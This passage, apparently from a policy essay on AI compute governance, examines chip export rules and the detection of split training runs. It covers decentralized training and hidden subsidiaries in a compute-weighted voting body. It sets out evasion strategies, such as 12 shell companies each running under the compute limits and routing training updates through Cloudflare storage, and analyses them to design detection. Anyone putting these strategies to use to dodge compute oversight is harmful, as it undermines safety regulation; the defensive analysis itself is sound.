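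A narrower US rule in the Federal Register (2026) has taken effect, making customer checks a condition of some chip export licences. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses its chips remotely, and the exporter has to list any remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia or six other places. An independent laboratory also has to confirm what the chips in each shipment can do.

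Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May that such subsidiaries need a licence (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

The remote-access rule of November 2026 comes closest to Egan and Heim's idea, because a data centre's customers now affect whether it may receive advanced chips. Morrison Foerster note that the rule applies when a seller has "knowledge" that the chips will serve restricted customers above the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to judge how well the rule works.

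A rule that depends on what a seller knows gives the seller less reason to investigate customers. The suspended Affiliates Rule was stricter because, as Squire Patton Boggs explains, a seller could break it without knowing who owned the customer. A compute-weighted body could take a middle course and fine providers that skipped the required checks, whether or not they suspected anything.

A provider that traces parent companies for export control already has much of the information the body would need to find two customers with the same parent.

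### How to add up divided AI workloads

Checking only customers above a compute threshold gives developers a reason to split large jobs into smaller orders that stay below it, a practice called compute structuring. In a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan recommended that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. They also recommended that the government collect regional totals of smaller orders every six months. A sudden rise in small orders from one country might mean that developers there are splitting up large jobs, or that more companies are using AI.

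Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a more precise method. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's operations, speed and data traffic without seeing its code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
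- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, so a method that delays it by three years or more is good enough.

Regular reporting of jobs is still mostly a proposal, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge. A voting body also can't assume that providers know their customers, since A's secret subsidiary would be one of them.

A developer could run the pieces of a job one after another, with each piece continuing from the model that the last one produced. It could also run them at the same time in several places and exchange updates, or disguise training as something else, such as weather forecasting. To detect this, the method has four steps:

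1. The provider measures each job's total operations, its speed, and the rate at which its machines exchange data. If all three are high, or the customer says that it is training a model, the job counts as "training". If only one or two are high, it counts as "potentially training". Otherwise it counts as "non-training".
2. For each customer, a program adds up training and potential training jobs that ran one after another.
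3. The program also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It then adds both kinds together. If any total is above the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an inspector looks into the customer.

For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ as the limit for sorting individual jobs, so that the program doesn't miss small pieces. If a developer ran three jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations with different providers, each would be below the legal threshold, but the program would add them up to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

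Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job doesn't help much, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. They accept that the program will flag some innocent jobs, but think this is a minor problem because so few companies can afford jobs of this size.

They analyzed the program but did not test it on real jobs, and they note that the public data on cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. They add that the method fails if a developer can train a large model in parallel pieces that exchange almost no data, because the program will treat the pieces as separate jobs.

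### Twelve shell companies and one training run

A second weakness matters more here. The program adds up a known customer's jobs, so it would not combine jobs from two companies that secretly belong to the same developer.

The limit on speed still gives some protection. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a customer below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would be about 2,100 H100s running at half their theoretical speed. Shell companies taking turns on one training run would each have to stay below the limit, so the run would still take at least three years.

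Shell companies that worked at the same time could evade the speed limit. Suppose a developer rented 2,000 H100s through each of 12 shell companies. Together the companies could perform just over 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, but each would perform less than 10²⁵ and stay under the speed limit, so the program would flag none of them. A regulator could add up jobs from different customers whenever their machines exchanged data, but it would have to find that traffic first.

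Seferis and Fist thought this traffic would be easy to notice. The experiments they cite trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers and cut data exchange by a factor of about 500. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained alone for 20 minutes (30 training steps) at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

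Compression made each update at least 146 times smaller. Participants also sent one update every 30 steps instead of one per step, so they exchanged about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. On several standard tests, the finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres.

Participants also did not connect to each other directly. They uploaded their updates to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the others downloaded them from there. An inspector looking for traffic between two of these clusters would see only that both used Cloudflare. The regular pattern of 20 minutes' work followed by a short exchange might still reveal that they were connected.

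*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained over 40 days. It got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have. The table compares both runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier one. The operations are estimates from the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word):

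| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone |

Training Covenant-72B took about 200 times fewer operations than a threshold of 10²⁶, so these runs do not yet show that a developer could train a frontier model this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still finds the trend unfavourable for regulators and warns that their ability to detect frontier training by physical means could weaken within a decade.

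*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread over several clusters from training that relies on contributions from a community. A developer with 12 shell companies would be doing the first kind, which should be easier because the developer controls every machine and doesn't have to guard against dishonest strangers. Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain useful in either case.

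Covenant-72B had to guard against strangers, including people who might submit the same work under two names to collect two rewards. Its software assigned each participant some of the training data and checked whether the participant's update improved the model more on that data than on other text. This check catches copied work, but it doesn't reveal whether two sets of chips have the same owner. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs and call this the minimum number of participants, because IDs can change hands. But if some people registered several IDs, the true number could be lower.

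### Searching 780 pairs of members

The body can also compare its members with each other. Two members may list the same beneficial owner or borrow from the same lender, or one may pay the other's bills. Staff may move back and forth between them, or chips may move from one to the other just before a count.

With 40 members, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs to compare. Suppose 4 pairs are really linked, and a test catches 95% of linked pairs but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would give:

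- 95% of 4, or about 4 true alarms
- 2% of 776, or about 16 false alarms

Four out of five alarms would be false. Each honest member belongs to 39 pairs, so if the errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The body should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, never as grounds for a penalty. It also shouldn't treat a chain of alarms as evidence that all the companies in it are under common control, because 20 alarms among 40 members could easily connect a dozen unrelated companies.

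Investigation would remove most of the false links. If investigators who read the contracts and bank records confirmed 90% of the true links and 5% of the false ones, about 3.4 true findings and 0.8 false ones would remain. This works only if they use evidence that wasn't used to flag the links. Two companies may share a law firm, a cloud provider and a director only because they have the same investor, and reviewing those facts again would repeat the mistake of treating them as commonly controlled.

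The same test would give more false alarms in a larger body. With 80 members there would be 3,160 pairs and about 63 false alarms. Investigators could start with pairs where common control would affect how the rules apply, such as two companies that would together exceed a cap.

### When hiding a link pays

Suppose A expects to gain *G* from a secret subsidiary, which costs *S* to set up and run. The chance of detection is *d*, and the penalty is *P*. If the body discovers the link before A benefits from it, the split pays when

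(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *P* + *S*.

If the body discovers the link only after an important vote, A may keep the gain and pay the penalty. The split then pays when *G* > *d* × *P* + *S*. The table shows the penalty at which A would break even if the gain were $100 million and the subsidiary cost $1 million:

| Chance of detection | Discovery before A benefits | Discovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
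| 5% | $1,880 million | $1,980 million |
| 10% | $890 million | $990 million |
| 25% | $296 million | $396 million |
| 50% | $98 million | $198 million |
| 80% | $24 million | $124 million |

Better detection deters undeclared control far more than a slightly larger fine does. If the chance of discovery before the vote rises from 10% to 25%, the necessary penalty falls by two thirds. Egan and Heim recommend paying whistleblowers, as US financial regulators do. This could greatly raise the chance of discovery, since the staff of a secret subsidiary often know who gives the orders. Using many subsidiaries is also riskier. If A has five and each has an independent 10% chance of discovery, A has a 41% chance of losing at least one, which may lead investigators to the rest.

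The waiting period helps because it gives the body time to find the link before A can use the votes. It should last until both the provider checks and the search for links are complete, with a minimum of perhaps a year. Waiting would add little to the cost of the subsidiary, because A could use the chips for ordinary business in the meantime.

Some gains are too large for any realistic penalty to offset. If releasing a model were worth $10 billion to A, and A had an even chance of escaping early detection, the penalty would also have to be about $10 billion. For such decisions, the body would do better to repeat its checks before the vote, and to reopen the decision if it found that a hidden subsidiary's votes had changed the result.

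Members should also be able to correct their declarations without penalty until an investigation begins. A would lose only the extra votes, so a new manager who discovered an old arrangement would have a reason to report it.

The body should demand stronger evidence for a penalty than for treating two companies as one. A one-in-four chance of common control may be enough to merge two members for a safety decision, but fining them hundreds of millions of dollars on that basis would be unfair. The fine could stay in a separate account during an appeal. The companies would need to see all the evidence against them except a whistleblower's name, and if they won, the body should restore their separate votes and pay their costs.

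### Who should run the registry?

All these measures depend on a registry that records who controls each member. Bitcoin's designer wanted to avoid this kind of trusted authority, but Douceur's result implies that a large system can't reliably count separate parties without one. Whoever runs the registry can take away a member's vote by declaring that two companies are one, or let a favoured developer keep two votes by not checking whether it controls both members.

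**A national government.** The US government already traces the owners of companies that use advanced chips, but Squire Patton Boggs reports that it suspended one of its ownership rules, the Affiliates Rule, in exchange for China's suspension of export controls on rare earths and related goods. If a registry followed US policy on ownership, a trade negotiation might determine whether two companies counted as one.

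Control over such rules can also shift within a government. BIS (2026) stated that its November rule on remote access was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Foreign developers would have good reason to doubt that a registry under the same government was independent, though this doesn't make the rule a bad one.

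**The industry.** Cloud companies have the best records and the most expertise. Egan and Heim warn that a new regulator would know much less than the companies it supervised, and recommend bringing in outside experts to guard against capture. The risk of capture would be greater in a body where the providers also vote. If B rents chips to D, it could report D as suspicious just before a close vote, or keep quiet about its own subsidiary. The registry should have outside auditors who can inspect providers' records, and should not suspend a member just because a competitor accuses it.

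Egan and Heim suggest an intergovernmental organisation for compute controls, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF has 40 recommendations that countries implement through their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards and asks its members to check customers from those countries more carefully.

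This would help with states that shelter their own companies. A government might refuse to reveal who owns its developers, or might certify that a state-controlled company is independent. The registry could count all companies from that country as one member until they proved they were independent of each other, which would reduce the country's votes under a rule that counted members. However, the FATF's high-risk list in August 2023 contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Listing the US or China would be much harder, because they have most of the leading developers and could withdraw.

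An international registry with separate investigators and a separate appeal panel seems the least bad choice. Members should fund it through a levy fixed several years ahead, so that no large member could threaten to cut its budget during an investigation. But governments would have to enforce most of its requests for documents, and a determined government could delay them.

### What cryptography can keep private

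The registry would hold the locations of data centres, the terms of chip leases and the home addresses of owners, all of which competitors and spies would want. Sharing information between competitors can also cause antitrust problems. Heim and Egan suggest that providers could reduce these problems by sending some of the information only to the government.

For comparisons between providers, they recommend private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the others. One common version works like this:

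1. Both providers use the same formula to turn each beneficial owner's ID number into another number, *h*.
2. The first provider raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a*, and the second raises each of its own to a secret power *b*. They calculate with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes the secret powers practically impossible to work out.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list.
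4. Since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, an owner on both lists produces the same final number on both. The other entries look random.

A provider could abuse this by entering the ID numbers of every well-known AI executive to find out who rents from its competitor. To prevent this, the registry could sign each genuine entry, and the providers could reject any without a signature. The method also finds only exact matches. If A has paid a stranger to own D on paper, A's owner and D's owner will have different ID numbers, so the comparison won't link them.

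A member could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that signed statements from its providers add up to the compute it claims, without revealing which providers it uses or what it pays them. It could also prove that none of its declared owners appears on another member's list of owners. The body could then publish each member's votes while keeping most of the records behind them secret.

But such a proof is only as reliable as the records it uses. If D has declared a false owner, it can still produce a valid proof that this owner has no link with A. To discover the lie, an investigator may have to read D's loan agreement, ask who negotiated it and find out what happens if D votes against A.
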